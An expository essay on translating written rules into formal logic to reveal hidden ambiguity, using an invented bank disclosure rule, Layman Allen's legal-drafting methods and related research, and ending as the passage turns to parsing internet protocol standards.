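# Formalizing written rules to expose hidden ambiguity

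## What an author has to decide when a rule is put into logic

To formalize a rule is to rewrite it as a formula, in a language where every expression has one exact meaning. Lawyers have done this to statutes, engineers to the requirements for aircraft and medical devices, and companies to the policies that their staff and software follow. One reason is that a computer can check a formula. Another is that translating the rule shows where the prose was unclear, because the translator has to settle whatever the prose left open. This can include how the parts of the rule connect, whom it covers, what its exceptions do, and what holds in cases it doesn't mention.

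A *reading* is one definite meaning that a prose rule can have, and a rule is *ambiguous* when it has two or more readings. Two formulas are *logically equivalent* when no possible situation makes one true and the other false. Equivalent formulas express the same reading, even if they look different. The *policy author* is the person or body that wrote the rule and can explain what they meant.

People often miss an ambiguity when they read a rule. In the handbook *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) call the usual cause unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind and doesn't notice that there is another. They discuss testing a sentence by giving it to ten people and comparing their interpretations, but object that even if all ten agree, an eleventh might still read it differently. Translating the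 rule into logic can reveal a second reading even when all ten agree.

One invented rule, for the staff or the software that answers the telephone at a bank, will serve to show most of the choices:

> The agent must not disclose account details unless the caller is verified or a supervisor approves and the request is logged.

### Scope

The scope of a word such as "not", "or" or "unless" is the part of the sentence that it governs. In the bank's rule the exception has three parts. Let V stand for "the caller is verified", S for "a supervisor approves" and L for "the request is logged". With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the translator has to put brackets somewhere, and there are two places for them:

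- V ∨ (S ∧ L). Logging matters only when the agent relies on a supervisor's approval. Call this the lenient reading.
- (V ∨ S) ∧ L. Logging matters every time. Call this the log-always reading.

Each letter can be true or false, which makes eight possible situations. The table goes through all of them.

| Caller verified (V) | Supervisor approves (S) | Request logged (L) | Lenient: V ∨ (S ∧ L) | Log-always: (V ∨ S) ∧ L |
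|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | ban lifted | ban lifted |
| yes | yes | no | ban lifted | ban stands |
| yes | no | yes | ban lifted | ban lifted |
| yes | no | no | ban lifted | ban stands |
| no | yes | yes | ban lifted | ban lifted |
| no | yes | no | ban stands | ban stands |
| no | no | yes | ban stands | ban stands |
| no | no | no | ban stands | ban stands |

The lenient reading lifts the ban in five situations and the log-always reading in three. They differ only when the caller is verified but nobody logged the request, whatever the supervisor does. To place the brackets, an author only has to decide whether the ban applies in that case.

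Berry and colleagues discuss a requirement with the same structure, for a system that must raise an alert about any aircraft that is "non-friendly" and on an unknown mission or able to reach restricted airspace in the next five minutes. If "non-friendly" applies to both conditions, a friendly aircraft never sets off the alert. If it applies only to the unknown mission, a friendly aircraft sets off the alert whenever it can reach restricted airspace within five minutes. The handbook suggests adding brackets, explaining the requirement's purpose in a comment, rewriting the sentence so that "non-friendly" appears twice, or stating a convention that "and" binds more tightly than "or", as it does in logic. That convention would give the lenient reading of the bank's rule, but it helps only if writer and reader both know about it, and Berry and colleagues warn against assuming it for ordinary English.

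"And the request is logged" could also be a separate duty, outside the exception, since some drafters write duties in the present tense ("the tenant pays the rent on the first"). On that reading, the agent may tell a verified caller the balance even if the request isn't logged, but the bank then breaks the separate duty to log it. The formulas above also don't specify whether the log entry has to come before the disclosure or can follow it, because expressing order in time requires additional operators, such as "before" and "until".

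### Exceptions

Once the brackets are in place, the whole exception can go under a single letter, E. The word "unless" now has to be translated too. Write F(D) for "disclosure is forbidden", P(D) for "disclosure is permitted", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". There are again two candidates:

- ¬E → F(D). If the exception does not apply, the rule forbids disclosure. If it does apply, this rule has no bearing on the case. On this reading "unless" only lifts the ban.
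- (¬E → F(D)) ∧ (E → P(D)). If the exception applies, the rule also grants a permission.

The author has to decide whether "unless" only lifts a ban or also grants permission, a choice similar to the one between "if" and "if and only if", which Layman Allen examined in his work on statutes. As long as the bank has no other rule on disclosure, an agent may never notice the difference. But suppose the fraud department adds a rule that the agent must not disclose the details of a frozen account. A verified caller then asks about a frozen account, and the agent logs the request. If "unless" only lifts the ban, the original rule no longer applies, and the agent must refuse under the fraud department's rule. If "unless" grants permission, one rule permits the disclosure and the other forbids it. In ordinary logic, with the usual assumption that nothing is both permitted and forbidden, this is a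 contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the formal rules are useless for this caller until someone repairs them.

Logicians have built systems that can handle such clashes, but the systems give different results. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, use rules whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them. If one rule permits an act, another forbids it, and the author has not ranked the two, neither conclusion follows. The frozen account would then have no effective ban. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, define an obligation with exceptions as one that follows from the norms and that no explicit permission contradicts. Under that definition the explicit permission overrides the ban, and the agent may read out the balance. Neither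 result is what a bank would want if it meant only to lift its own ban for verified callers.

A translator can also make an exception too strong. Governatori and colleagues take a norm against U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. A translator who can express only obligations might write the exception as an obligation to make a U-turn where there is a sign. If that obligation outranks the ban, every driver who reaches the sign must turn around. Governatori and colleagues therefore prefer rules that can block a prohibition, or support a permission, without creating a duty.

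Governatori and colleagues' encoding of a real statute shows how easily an author can choose between lifting a ban and granting a permission without saying so. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 prohibits credit activity by anyone who does not hold a licence authorizing it. Read literally, that is a ban on the unlicensed. The encoding instead bans everybody and adds a stronger rule under which a licence gives permission. The word "authorising" in the Act gives this reading some support. But the permission is now a separate rule, and it would conflict with any later ban on something that licence holders do.

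Logic textbooks have traditionally treated "unless" as "if not", but von Fintel (1991) argued in *Exceptive Conditionals* that no truth table can capture it. In *Unless*, Nadathur and Lassiter tested how ordinary readers understand the word. They showed 160 people displays of 20 red and blue marbles, some with dots, and asked whether sentences such as "No marble has a dot unless it is blue" were true. The red marbles always fitted the sentence, while the share of blue marbles with dots varied.

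When every blue marble had a dot, 96% of the answers were "true". When between 20% and 80% of them had dots, 73% to 79% of the answers were "true", compared with about 2% for plainly false sentences. If "unless" strictly meant that all the blue marbles had dots, people should have rejected the sentence in these mixed cases. When no blue marble had a dot, acceptance fell to 5.5%. With "every" in place of "no", acceptance in the mixed cases was between 41% and 66%. Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that readers tend to infer the two-way meaning, but that a writer can cancel the inference. On their account, "unless" does presuppose that the exception makes some difference.

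Going from sentences about marbles to rules about duties is an extrapolation. Still, the bank's rule (no disclosure unless the caller is verified) has the same form as the sentences with "no". A policy author who relies on readers to infer a permission from such a rule, or relies on them not to, should expect a fair number to do the opposite.

### Quantifiers

A quantifier, such as "every" or "some", expresses how many things a rule covers. When a sentence has two quantifiers, their logical order matters, but English word order doesn't reliably show it. Another rule from the same bank is "A supervisor must approve every refund." Here, A(s, r) means "supervisor s approves refund r", ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is at least one".

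- ∀r ∃s A(s, r). For every refund there is some supervisor who approves it, and different refunds may have different supervisors.
- ∃s ∀r A(s, r). There is one supervisor who approves all the refunds.

Suppose there are two supervisors, Ana and Ben, and two refunds, one for a lost card and one for a double charge. Ana approves only the first and Ben only the second. The ∀∃ formula is true because each refund has a supervisor who approved it, but the ∃∀ formula is false because no single supervisor approved both. With two supervisors and two refunds, there are four possible approvals and so sixteen combinations of who approved what. The ∀∃ formula is true in nine of them and the ∃∀ formula in seven. They differ only in the case above and the same case with Ana and Ben swapped.

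The smallest example that separates the two readings has two supervisors and two refunds, because the readings agree whenever an office has only one supervisor or a day has only one refund. Staff at a branch could follow the rule for years and discover that it has two meanings only when the branch hires a second supervisor. Berry and colleagues give "All linguists prefer a theory" as the standard case, since the linguists may or may not all prefer the same theory. They also cite "All lights have their switch", which fits both a room with one shared switch and a room with many.

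The word "must" adds another choice because it also has a scope. If a bank's rule says that one supervisor must approve all refunds, the bank may mean a particular supervisor, or it may accept any supervisor as long as the same one approves them all. With O for "it is obligatory that", the first policy is ∃s O(∀r A(s, r)) and the second is O(∃s ∀r A(s, r)). If the bank meant Ana but Ben approves all the refunds, he satisfies only the second policy.

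### Defaults

A default is a conclusion that holds unless something defeats it. The most consequential default in a set of rules is often an unwritten one, which determines whether acts the rules never mention are allowed. For example, a caller asks a bank's agent to change the postal address on an account, and the bank has rules about disclosure and refunds but none about addresses. Under an open default, anything not forbidden is allowed, so the agent can make the change, while under a closed default, anything not allowed is forbidden, so the agent has to refuse.

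Governatori and colleagues set out the traditional distinction between two senses of "permitted": an act is weakly permitted when a code does not prohibit it, and strongly permitted when the code explicitly permits it. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) uses a policy language that applies the same distinction to compliance. An action complies strongly when the policy implies that it is permitted, and weakly when the policy does not imply that it is forbidden. Changing the postal address complies only weakly with the bank's rules, and the bank has to decide whether that is enough.

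The default also interacts with the meaning of "unless", and the combinations are easy to get wrong. The next table assumes a verified caller whose request the agent has logged, so the exception applies wherever the brackets are placed.

| What "unless" does | Default | Ordinary account | Frozen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| lifts the ban | open | disclosure allowed | disclosure forbidden |
| lifts the ban | closed | disclosure forbidden | disclosure forbidden |
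| grants permission | open | disclosure allowed | rules conflict |
| grants permission | closed | disclosure allowed | rules conflict |

In the second row, where "unless" only lifts the ban and the default is closed, nobody ever hears their balance, because a closed default allows only what is explicitly permitted, and lifting a ban does not grant permission. The exception then has no effect, and the readers in the marble experiment would not accept an "unless" that has none. A bank that wants a closed default has to write its exceptions as permissions and rank them against its other bans.

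Single rules can also contain defaults, signaled by words such as "normally" and "typically". "Agents reply to letters within two days" is a strict rule, and one reply on the third day breaks it. "Agents typically reply to letters within two days" allows exceptions, but the author must still decide what counts as an exception and which rule takes priority when two such rules conflict. Inclezan borrows an example from the designers of the policy language, Gelfond and Lobo. A military officer may not command a mission that the officer authorized, but a colonel may command a mission that the colonel authorized. A colonel is a military officer, so if both statements are strict, they contradict each other as soon as a colonel authorizes a mission. Gelfond and Lobo therefore assumed that both held only "normally" and that the statement about colonels took priority.

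Inclezan objects to this procedure, even though most readers would probably make the same guess, because the person who writes the formulas may know less about the army than the person who wrote the policy. Such guesses also become harder to make, and harder to automate, as policies grow. She proposes instead to show the policy author the two original sentences and the condition under which they conflict, and let the author decide.

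### "Must", "should" and "may"

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Its simplest versions need only one operator, O(a), which means that a is obligatory. An act a is forbidden when O(¬a) holds and permitted, written P(a), when O(¬a) does not hold. Actual rules use a larger vocabulary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists "must", "ought", "permissible" and "optional" as separate notions. Some of these differences depend only on where "not" falls. "The agent may not disclose the balance" usually means ¬P(D), a prohibition on disclosing it, but it can also mean P(¬D), permission not to disclose it.

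The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards of the internet, defines the words its standards use for requirements. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) makes MUST an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for valid reasons in particular circumstances, provided that whoever departs from the recommendation has understood and weighed the implications. MAY marks an item as "truly optional". Bradner wrote that the key words are often capitalized, which left readers unsure whether a lowercase "must" or "should" had the defined meaning. In 2017 Barry Leiba amended the document so that only the capitalized words have the special meanings.

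"Should", in Bradner's sense, is harder to put into logic than "must", which can be written as O. A rule that holds "normally" allows exceptions, but it leaves out the requirement to weigh the consequences before making one. That requirement is about how a person decides, so a record of what they did may not show whether they met it. An author who writes "the agent should confirm the address" might mean a duty with a list of exceptions, a duty to either confirm or write down a reason for not confirming, or advice. Each has a different formula, though advice may have none.

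Governatori and colleagues observe that permissions cannot be violated, which authors tend to overlook when they write "may". Suppose the bank writes: "The agent may offer a refund to a caller who has waited more than an hour." An agent who never offers a refund complies with this rule. If the bank wanted those callers to get their money, it needed "must". If it wanted to stop refunds to everyone else, it needed "only", because without that word, the bank's default determines whether a caller who waited ten minutes can get a refund. A permission can still create duties for others. Under Bradner's definition of MAY, a product that omits an option must keep working with products that include it.

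An author who formalizes "must" also has to decide how to represent what follows a breach. Governatori and colleagues describe a customer who has to pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay it with 5% interest, or else with 10%. The customer misses the first two stages and eventually pays in full with 10% interest. If the terms are written as three separate obligations, the customer has committed two breaches. If they are written as one obligation with an ordered list of fallbacks, the customer has complied, which Governatori and colleagues take to be the legal view. The amount due is the same either way, but whether the customer broke the contract may matter a great deal if another clause allows the supplier to cancel after a breach.

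### Ambiguity, vagueness, silence and contradiction

A rule is *underspecified* when it doesn't settle a case that it should. This can happen because the rule is ambiguous and its different readings lead to different results, because it is vague, or because it doesn't address the case. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Berry and colleagues give the example of "tall", since no amount of thought or investigation will show whether a man of 1.8 meters is tall. In the bank's rule, "account details" is vague. It clearly includes the balance and clearly excludes the branch's address, but the bare fact that somebody has an account is a borderline case. Vagueness differs from generality, as in "supervisor", which covers both day and night supervisors. Nobody needs to choose between them to apply the rule. By contrast, "bank" in a sentence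 about reaching the bank has separate senses (a river's edge and a financial institution), and a reader has to pick one.

Formalization deals with ambiguity far better than with vagueness. If V stands for "the caller is verified", V is either true or false in every row of the truth table. A caller who gets two of the three security questions right is not clearly verified or unverified, but the formula doesn't show this. To expose the problem, the author also has to define V, for example as three correct answers. That removes the borderline case, but it may shut out a customer who has forgotten the name of a childhood pet. An author may reasonably prefer to keep the vague word and trust the agent's judgment.

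Silence means that no rule applies, as with the postal address. The author can then add a rule or state a default. Contradiction means that the rules give incompatible answers, which can happen even when each rule is clear by itself. If "unless" grants permission, the rules conflict for a verified caller with a frozen account, and the author has to rank them or rewrite one.

The names for these defects vary between fields, which can mislead. Inclezan calls a policy inconsistent, in the ordinary sense, when strict rules both permit and forbid an action. She calls it "underspecified" only when no rule applies, either because none concerns the action or because the situation doesn't meet the conditions of those that do. In the second case, her framework reports the unmet conditions. She calls a policy "ambiguous" when two rules that hold "normally" conflict and the author has ranked neither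 above the other, even though each formula has a single meaning. The bank's sentence about verified callers is ambiguous in the linguist's sense, because the sentence itself has several meanings, and "ambiguous" has that sense from here on.

Inclezan's framework also checks for problems between permissions and obligations and ranks them by urgency. The most urgent is an obligation to do something the policy forbids, as when an officer's superior orders her to command a mission she authorized. An obligation to refrain from something the policy permits is less urgent, and an obligation to do something the permissions don't cover is the least urgent.

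### How a solver compares two readings

A person can fill in a truth table for three letters by hand. Each additional letter doubles the number of rows, so a policy with thirty conditions has more than a billion. A solver is a program that decides whether any situation satisfies a given set of formulas, usually without checking every row.

To compare two readings A and B, one gives the solver a formula that is true exactly where they disagree:

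(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

A solver can compare two readings of a rule using a formula that is true only when they give different results. If no situation satisfies the formula, the readings are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns a situation that does, called a *distinguishing situation*.

For the bank's rule, let A be V ∨ (S ∧ L) and B be (V ∨ S) ∧ L. If L is true, A and B both reduce to V ∨ S, so they agree. If L is false, A reduces to V and B is false, so they disagree exactly when V is true. The formula of disagreement therefore simplifies to V ∧ ¬L, and a solver might return V true, S false, L false. The author can decide this case without using logic: "A caller has passed the identity check. No supervisor is involved, and nobody has logged the request. May the agent read out the balance?" Answering yes rules out the log-always reading, and answering no rules out the lenient one.

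An example helps an author choose between two readings of a rule only if the readings give different results for it. Berry and colleagues suggest two test cases for the aircraft alert. In the first, a friendly aircraft raises no alarm, which rules out the reading on which a friendly aircraft near restricted airspace would raise one. In the second, a non-friendly aircraft about to enter restricted airspace raises an alarm. Both readings give this result, so the second test can't help anyone choose between them, though it may be useful to an engineer checking the finished system.

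The same method works for the other choices. An SMT solver, which handles numbers as well as "and" and "or", can compare two readings of a requirement that a screen use its small format "for up to 12 aircraft". Given n ≤ 12 and n < 12, it returns n = 12, the only whole number on which they differ. For the refund rule, an author can specify two supervisors and two refunds and have the solver search for a combination of approvals that satisfies ∀∃ but not ∃∀. If it finds one, the readings differ. If it finds none, they may still differ in a larger office, just as a search with only one supervisor would find no difference even though two supervisors could reveal one. To find the conflict over the frozen account, the author gives the solver the rules, the facts of the call and the condition that nothing is both permitted and forbidden, then checks whether they can all be true together. They can't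 if "unless" grants permission.

Two readings can also be equivalent in practice but not in logic. If the bank's telephone system logs every call automatically, L is always true, and a solver given that fact will find no situation that distinguishes the readings. The ambiguity then matters only if the logging fails. Berry and colleagues retell a more dangerous example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in which a requirement called for pumps to shut off if the water level stayed above 100 meters for more than four seconds. That could refer to the average level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (another kind of average) or the minimum. In a calm tank these are all the same. The engineers chose the minimum, apparently without noticing the alternatives. But in a tank with large, fast waves, the minimum can stay below the limit while the water is dangerously high. Berry and colleagues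 admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because the text didn't mention waves.

### Which reading the author meant

A solver can prove that two formulas differ and produce a case where they do, but it cannot determine which one the author meant, because neither formula contains that information. It also cannot suggest a reading that nobody wrote down. If the engineers with the pumps had formalized their requirement, they would most likely have written only one formula, about the minimum, and a solver would have had nothing to compare it with. A translator, like a reader, can choose one reading without noticing the ambiguity, and the resulting formula then looks more trustworthy than it is.

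Translators also make simple mistakes. In the example about the colonel, the English permits a colonel to command a mission that the colonel authorized. Inclezan's printed formula requires only that the person be a colonel, so it permits colonels to command any mission. The omission doesn't affect her argument, which concerns missions that colonels did authorize. Under a closed default, however, it would give colonels a good deal of authority that the English does not. Her framework keeps the original English attached to every formula, which at least gives the policy author a chance to notice the error. The paper does not test whether policy authors would notice. It offers definitions and a worked example, and leaves to future work a version that policy writers could use comfortably.

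Berry and colleagues are also cautious about using formalization to find ambiguities, which they describe as a hope. They judge that perhaps the most effective methods are comparing how different people interpret the document and reporting an interpretation back to its author. Both take more of people's time, but they combine well with logic. Asking two people about a distinguishing situation, where different readings of the rule give different results, is an easy way to find out whether they disagree. Turning a formula back into prose (a *back-translation*) gives the author something definite to correct.

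All of this assumes that the author can be reached and has an answer. A person who wrote a will is dead by the time anybody applies it. In countries whose law descends from Britain's, courts tend to read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which decides the case without discovering what that party meant. Some authors leave a point open on purpose. Berry and colleagues cite the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, who saw value in careful ambiguity because it lets the parties to a large project move on before they have resolved every conflict. Often the author has never thought about the case. A manager at the bank who hears about the verified caller and the missing log entry may have no earlier intention to report, in which case her answer is a new decision about what the rule should be.

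## Layman Allen's use of symbolic logic in legal drafting

Judges often end up deciding situations that a legal document leaves unresolved. In *Symbolic Logic*, published in the *Yale Law Journal*, Layman Allen (1957) traced a large amount of litigation over statutes, contracts and wills to drafters who had failed to make their meaning clear. The article offered drafters a way to catch the problem while they were still writing.

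Allen was not the first to use logic this way. In the late 1930s the Prudential Life Insurance Company had two sets of rules for policyholders who wanted to rearrange their premium payments, which it assumed were equivalent. A mathematician showed that they gave different results in four possible situations. Engholm (1976), in *Logic and Laws*, retells the story and concedes that the company's lawyers might also have found the four cases, given enough time. Allen's 1957 article added a procedure that a lawyer could follow without learning a mathematical notation.

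### Six connectives and four steps

The procedure uses six ways of connecting statements. Drafters write the conditions above a line and the consequence below it, in capitals.

| Connective | Meaning | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | if P, then Q | a single line between P and Q |
| Coimplication | if P, then Q; and if not P, then not Q | a double line between P and Q |
| Conjunction | both P and Q | & |
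| Inclusive disjunction | P or Q or both | &OR |
| Exclusive disjunction | P or Q but not both | OR |
| Negation | not P | NOT |

Allen called the result "systematically-pulverized" form, and his first legal example comes from section 397 of the Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American contract law. Under that section, if one party breaks a promise and the breach is serious enough, the other party no longer has to perform a duty in return. A drafter converts it in four steps:

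1. Break the sentence into its elements. Here P is "one party's breach is so material that it justifies the other party's refusal to perform a duty", and Q is "the breach discharges that duty".
2. Rearrange the elements into roughly the form "if P, then Q".
3. Find the schematic form, which in this case is P above a single line and Q below it.
4. Write the words back in place of the letters.

In the third step, the drafter has to choose between a single and a double line. With a single line, section 397 covers serious breaches and leaves minor ones to other rules. With a double line, it would also provide that a minor breach, such as a delivery one hour late, leaves the other party's duty in place. Allen draws the single line without comment, and he has not yet introduced the double line in the article.

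### "If" and "if and only if"

Statutes often attach a legal consequence to a fact without stating whether other facts could have the same consequence. Courts sometimes decide that they could. Just as often, according to Allen, courts apply the maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (to mention one thing is to exclude the others), which turns "if" into "if and only if". He cites three Illinois decisions from 1956 to show courts applying the maxim in some cases and rejecting it in others.

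Section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, a model law on the sale of goods, allows a seller to cancel a sale when three conditions are met: the seller has not delivered the goods, the buyer has defaulted in one of several ways, and the seller gives the buyer notice. For each condition, the drafter can ask whether the seller loses the right to cancel when that condition alone is missing. These three yes-or-no questions give 2³ = 8 possible readings, and each additional condition would double that number.

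A seller who still has the goods after the buyer has backed out might cancel without telling the buyer. If notice is sufficient but not necessary, section 65 does not settle whether the cancellation is valid, though another section may. If notice is necessary, the cancellation fails. Allen preferred the first reading because section 61 of the same act appeared to give sellers another way to cancel.

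That second route also shows why "if and only if" differs from a closed default, under which anything not allowed is forbidden. Either would stop the seller if section 65 stood alone. But a closed default no longer applies once section 61 grants permission, whereas an "if and only if" in section 65 would contradict section 61.

### Two kinds of "or"

If a bank promises a customer "a refund or a credit", the "or" could mean only one of the two, or it could allow both. The pulverized form has a separate symbol for each meaning. In section 65 the context shows that "or" allows both, since nobody would want a seller to lose the right to cancel because the buyer had defaulted in two ways instead of one.

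In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v. Simpson* (1944), the best-known case in the article, a man had left the remainder of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects, to be selected by his executors. English law allowed executors to make such a selection only if every object they could choose was charitable. Most of the judges in the House of Lords read "or" as also letting the executors give money to benevolent objects that were not charitable, so the gift failed. An inclusive "or" and an exclusive "or" both lead to that result, and the gift would have survived only if "or" had meant "and", or if "benevolent" had been another word for "charitable".

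Allen had little doubt that a drafter forced to pick a symbol for this "or" would have written a valid will. That seems too confident. Having to pick a symbol would have made the drafter think about the word, but only someone who knew the rule about charities would have seen that the will's validity depended on it.

Courts have also, in effect, read "or" as "and", as Engholm remarks of a 1901 Massachusetts decision. The state's constitution prohibits "cruel or unusual punishments", and the first person sentenced to electrocution there argued that the method was unusual. The state's highest court answered that "unusual" had to be read together with "cruel".

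### Two conditions and two consequences

A sentence with two conditions and two consequences can, on Allen's count, stand for any one of at least twenty different pairs of implications. The following rule for a bank's agents has that form:

> When a caller reports a lost card and a disputed charge, the agent must block the card and open a claim.

Let P₁ be the report of a lost card, P₂ the report of a disputed charge, Q₁ blocking the card and Q₂ opening a claim. Two of the possible readings are:

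- (P₁ ∧ P₂) → (Q₁ ∧ Q₂). A caller who reports both problems gets both responses.
- (P₁ → Q₁) ∧ (P₂ → Q₂). Each problem gets its own response.

The two formulas differ when a caller has lost a card but is not disputing a charge. The second requires the agent to block the card, while the first imposes no duty. The article also lists the crossed reading, in which a lost card leads to a claim and a disputed charge leads to a blocked card, though no bank would intend it.

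The article prints five pairs and does not explain the figure of twenty. If the two implications must use all four parts between them, there are 24 ways to write a pair, but some are equivalent. For example, if a lost card alone requires both responses, a rule requiring a claim when the caller reports both a lost card and a disputed charge is redundant. Counting equivalent pairs once leaves 14 readings, and common sense rules out several of those.

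Allen attributes the twenty pairs to his diagram of the sentence, and suggests in a footnote that drafters could make a statement more or less general by varying its complexity. The attribution is a mistake if the diagram is a formula, because the formula (P₁ ∧ P₂) → (Q₁ ∧ Q₂) means only that P₁ and P₂ together require both Q₁ and Q₂. The ambiguity is in the English sentence, and the drafter removes it by writing down one formula.

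### Missing links and surplus words

Breaking a rule into parts can also reveal that a part is missing. Jerome Hall, an authority on criminal law, had proposed a replacement for the M'Naghten rule, the 1843 English test for the insanity defense. In the first part of Hall's rule, a person commits no crime if mental disease leaves them unable to understand what they are doing and to control their conduct. In the second part, the jury decides whether the defendant lacked the capacity to understand the physical nature and consequences of the act, and whether they lacked the capacity to realize that it was morally wrong.

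When Allen laid out the two parts of Hall's text, he found nothing to connect them. If a jury decides that the defendant understood the act but could not realize that it was wrong, the text does not settle whether there was a crime. Allen added a link under which either incapacity is enough to rule out a crime, and admitted in a footnote that Hall might have required both. He was working from the text alone, so the link is a guess about what Hall meant.

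It is harder to decide whether to delete surplus words. One section of the Uniform Sales Act gives unpaid sellers certain rights even though ownership of the goods may have passed to the buyer. Allen notes that the phrase about ownership has no logical effect, so a drafter could omit it without changing the meaning. Engholm later showed the risk of such omissions with an imagined law that makes a dynamite manufacturer liable for injuries from an explosion "whether or not" the injured person was also negligent. Those words are logically redundant, and a computer-assisted drafting method of the 1970s would have deleted them. Without them, however, a court might apply the older judge-made rule that a victim's own negligence can defeat the claim. Logically equivalent texts can therefore lead to different judgments, because courts add conditions that the texts don't state.

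### Deliberate and inadvertent uncertainty

The federal judge Jerome Frank had written that courts must fill gaps in statutes because many statutes need to be general and others are ineptly drafted. Allen wanted to reduce only the gaps that come from inept drafting.

Allen and Saxon (1994), in *Controlling Inadvertent Ambiguity in the Logical Structure of Legal Drafting*, distinguish vague words from ambiguity about how the parts of a rule connect. Drafters usually choose vague words on purpose. The American commercial code, for example, requires some actions to happen "seasonably", which means within a reasonable time if the parties haven't agreed on a time. Such words help legislators compromise, leave decisions to courts or agencies, and let the law adapt without a new statute. Structural ambiguity seems to be mostly accidental. Allen and Saxon base both claims on their experience of reading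 legal texts for nearly four decades, and they offer no count. There are exceptions. Engholm describes legislators who leave the structure of a sentence unclear as a compromise, with each side hoping to interpret it in its own favor later.

Allen's method allows a drafter to keep an ambiguity deliberately. In the 1957 version, the drafter can do this by using the ordinary words "or" and "if … then" instead of the symbols with fixed meanings. But a reader who finds a plain "or" cannot be sure whether the drafter chose it or forgot to think about it. Allen (1980), in *Language, Law, and Logic*, used typography to address this problem. Capital letters mark a term in its defined sense, a small "o" after the capitals marks the ordinary sense, and a small "a" marks an ambiguity that the drafter intends and wants to disclose. A plain lowercase word means that the drafter either did not consider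 the question or prefers not to reveal the answer.

How much a drafter may want to leave open becomes clear from Article 235 of the treaty that established the European Economic Community. It provided for the Council, the body of national ministers, to take "appropriate measures" when the Community needed to act and the treaty had not supplied the powers. Allen and Saxon put four multiple-choice questions about this single sentence:

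- Does "if" also settle what happens when the Community does not need to act or already has the powers? (two answers)
- The Council must act unanimously, on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the European Parliament. Does the sentence also settle what happens when one of these is missing? (two answers)
- Does "shall" give the Council a duty, a power that it must use, or a power that it may use? (three answers)
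- What is the opposite of "shall" here? The Council might, for example, lack the power, or have the power but be forbidden to use it. (six answers)

If the answers were independent, there would be 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 readings. But some answers rule out others, and the fourth question does not arise if the first two answers are both no, so 30 readings remain. Besides a draft for each of these, the article describes 44 intermediate drafts, which settle some questions and leave others open. For instance, a legislature could decide that the Council has a power and leave the courts to decide what follows when Parliament has not been consulted.

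The new drafts rely on a vocabulary of 35 defined terms, which contains a slip. As printed, "it is forbidden that a" means that there is a violation if a is *not* so, which is also the definition of "it is obligatory that a". Taken literally, the vocabulary does not distinguish banning an act from requiring it.

### The experiment on New York's plain-language law

In the late 1970s New York began to require clear, everyday language in leases and consumer contracts. In *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, Allen and Engholm (1980) listed eighteen links between conditions and results that readers of this law had to work out for themselves. They rewrote the law using normalization, a successor to systematic pulverization that arranges ordinary English sentences in an indented outline and connects them with "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if … then".

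They then tested the two versions on lay people, law students and lawyers. Half of each group used the normalized version and half used the original. Everyone answered the same ten questions, each describing a situation and asking whether a particular result followed from the law. In preliminary results from 89 people, all three groups were about 80% more accurate with the normalized version, with no significant difference in time. In earlier comparisons using sections of the federal tax code, law students had been about 30% more accurate and 20% faster with normalized text.

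The footnote reporting these figures gives percentages without the underlying scores, so "80% more accurate" could mean nine correct answers instead of five, or a smaller difference. Also, people with the normalized version studied a memorandum explaining the format, with practice problems, before they answered the questions, while the others received it only afterward, so some of the gain may have come from the training.

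One of the ten questions points to a more serious problem, because the original text and the normalized version give different answers. A consumer signs a contract for a $450 freezer and a supply of frozen food, then sues because the freezer is defective. The contract uses technical language, although the seller tried in good faith to comply with the law. The question is whether it follows from the law that the contract is valid despite the violation. Under the original text it does, because a violation never makes a contract void, whether or not the seller acted in good faith. Under the normalized version it does not, because this protection is listed among the results that follow only when the seller did *not* attempt in good faith to comply.

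Allen and Engholm present the rewriting mainly as a way to make the structure explicit, but here it changed the rule by removing the protection for contracts of sellers who had tried to obey the law. If the correct answer to this question was based on the normalized version, people who had read the actual law correctly lost a point.

### Obstacles to ordinary use

More than two decades after the first article, Allen and Engholm still complained that drafters rarely defined the words that connect the parts of a rule, and Allen and Saxon repeated the complaint in 1994. Some of the obstacles are documented, but nobody seems to have measured how much each one mattered.

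Supporters of the rival computer-assisted method objected that the format of pulverized statutes was confusing to read and that drafters had no fixed rules for producing it. Allen had already partly conceded the second point when he wrote that a drafter must decide by intuition how far to break a sentence down. Normalization made the text easier to read, but later work brought back some of the difficulty. Allen counted more than 4,000 senses of "unless", and Allen and Engholm proposed subscripts to tell them apart. They recommended, however, that drafters avoid the subscripts for most tasks and keep to the five basic connectives.

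Lack of training was another obstacle. Engholm reported that most lawyers learned little or no symbolic logic, and four years later Allen and Engholm found that courses in it were still rare in American law schools.

The last obstacle was drafters' lack of authority, which better training would not have fixed. Edward Craft, a principal drafter of the 1954 federal tax code, told Engholm that drafters sometimes recognized an ambiguity but left it in because they had no authority to settle the policy question behind it and could not get a decision from those who did before the draft became law.

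## Internet protocol standards read by a parser

Allen's procedure works only if the drafter notices that a sentence has a second reading. A grammar-based parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence fit together, can list every reading its grammar allows, including some that no person would consider. In *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation*, posted in 2020 and published in 2021 at SIGCOMM, a networking conference, Yen, Lévai and colleagues applied such a parser to the standards that define how computers communicate over the internet. The paper predates current language models and describes generating code directly with a language model as an open research problem.

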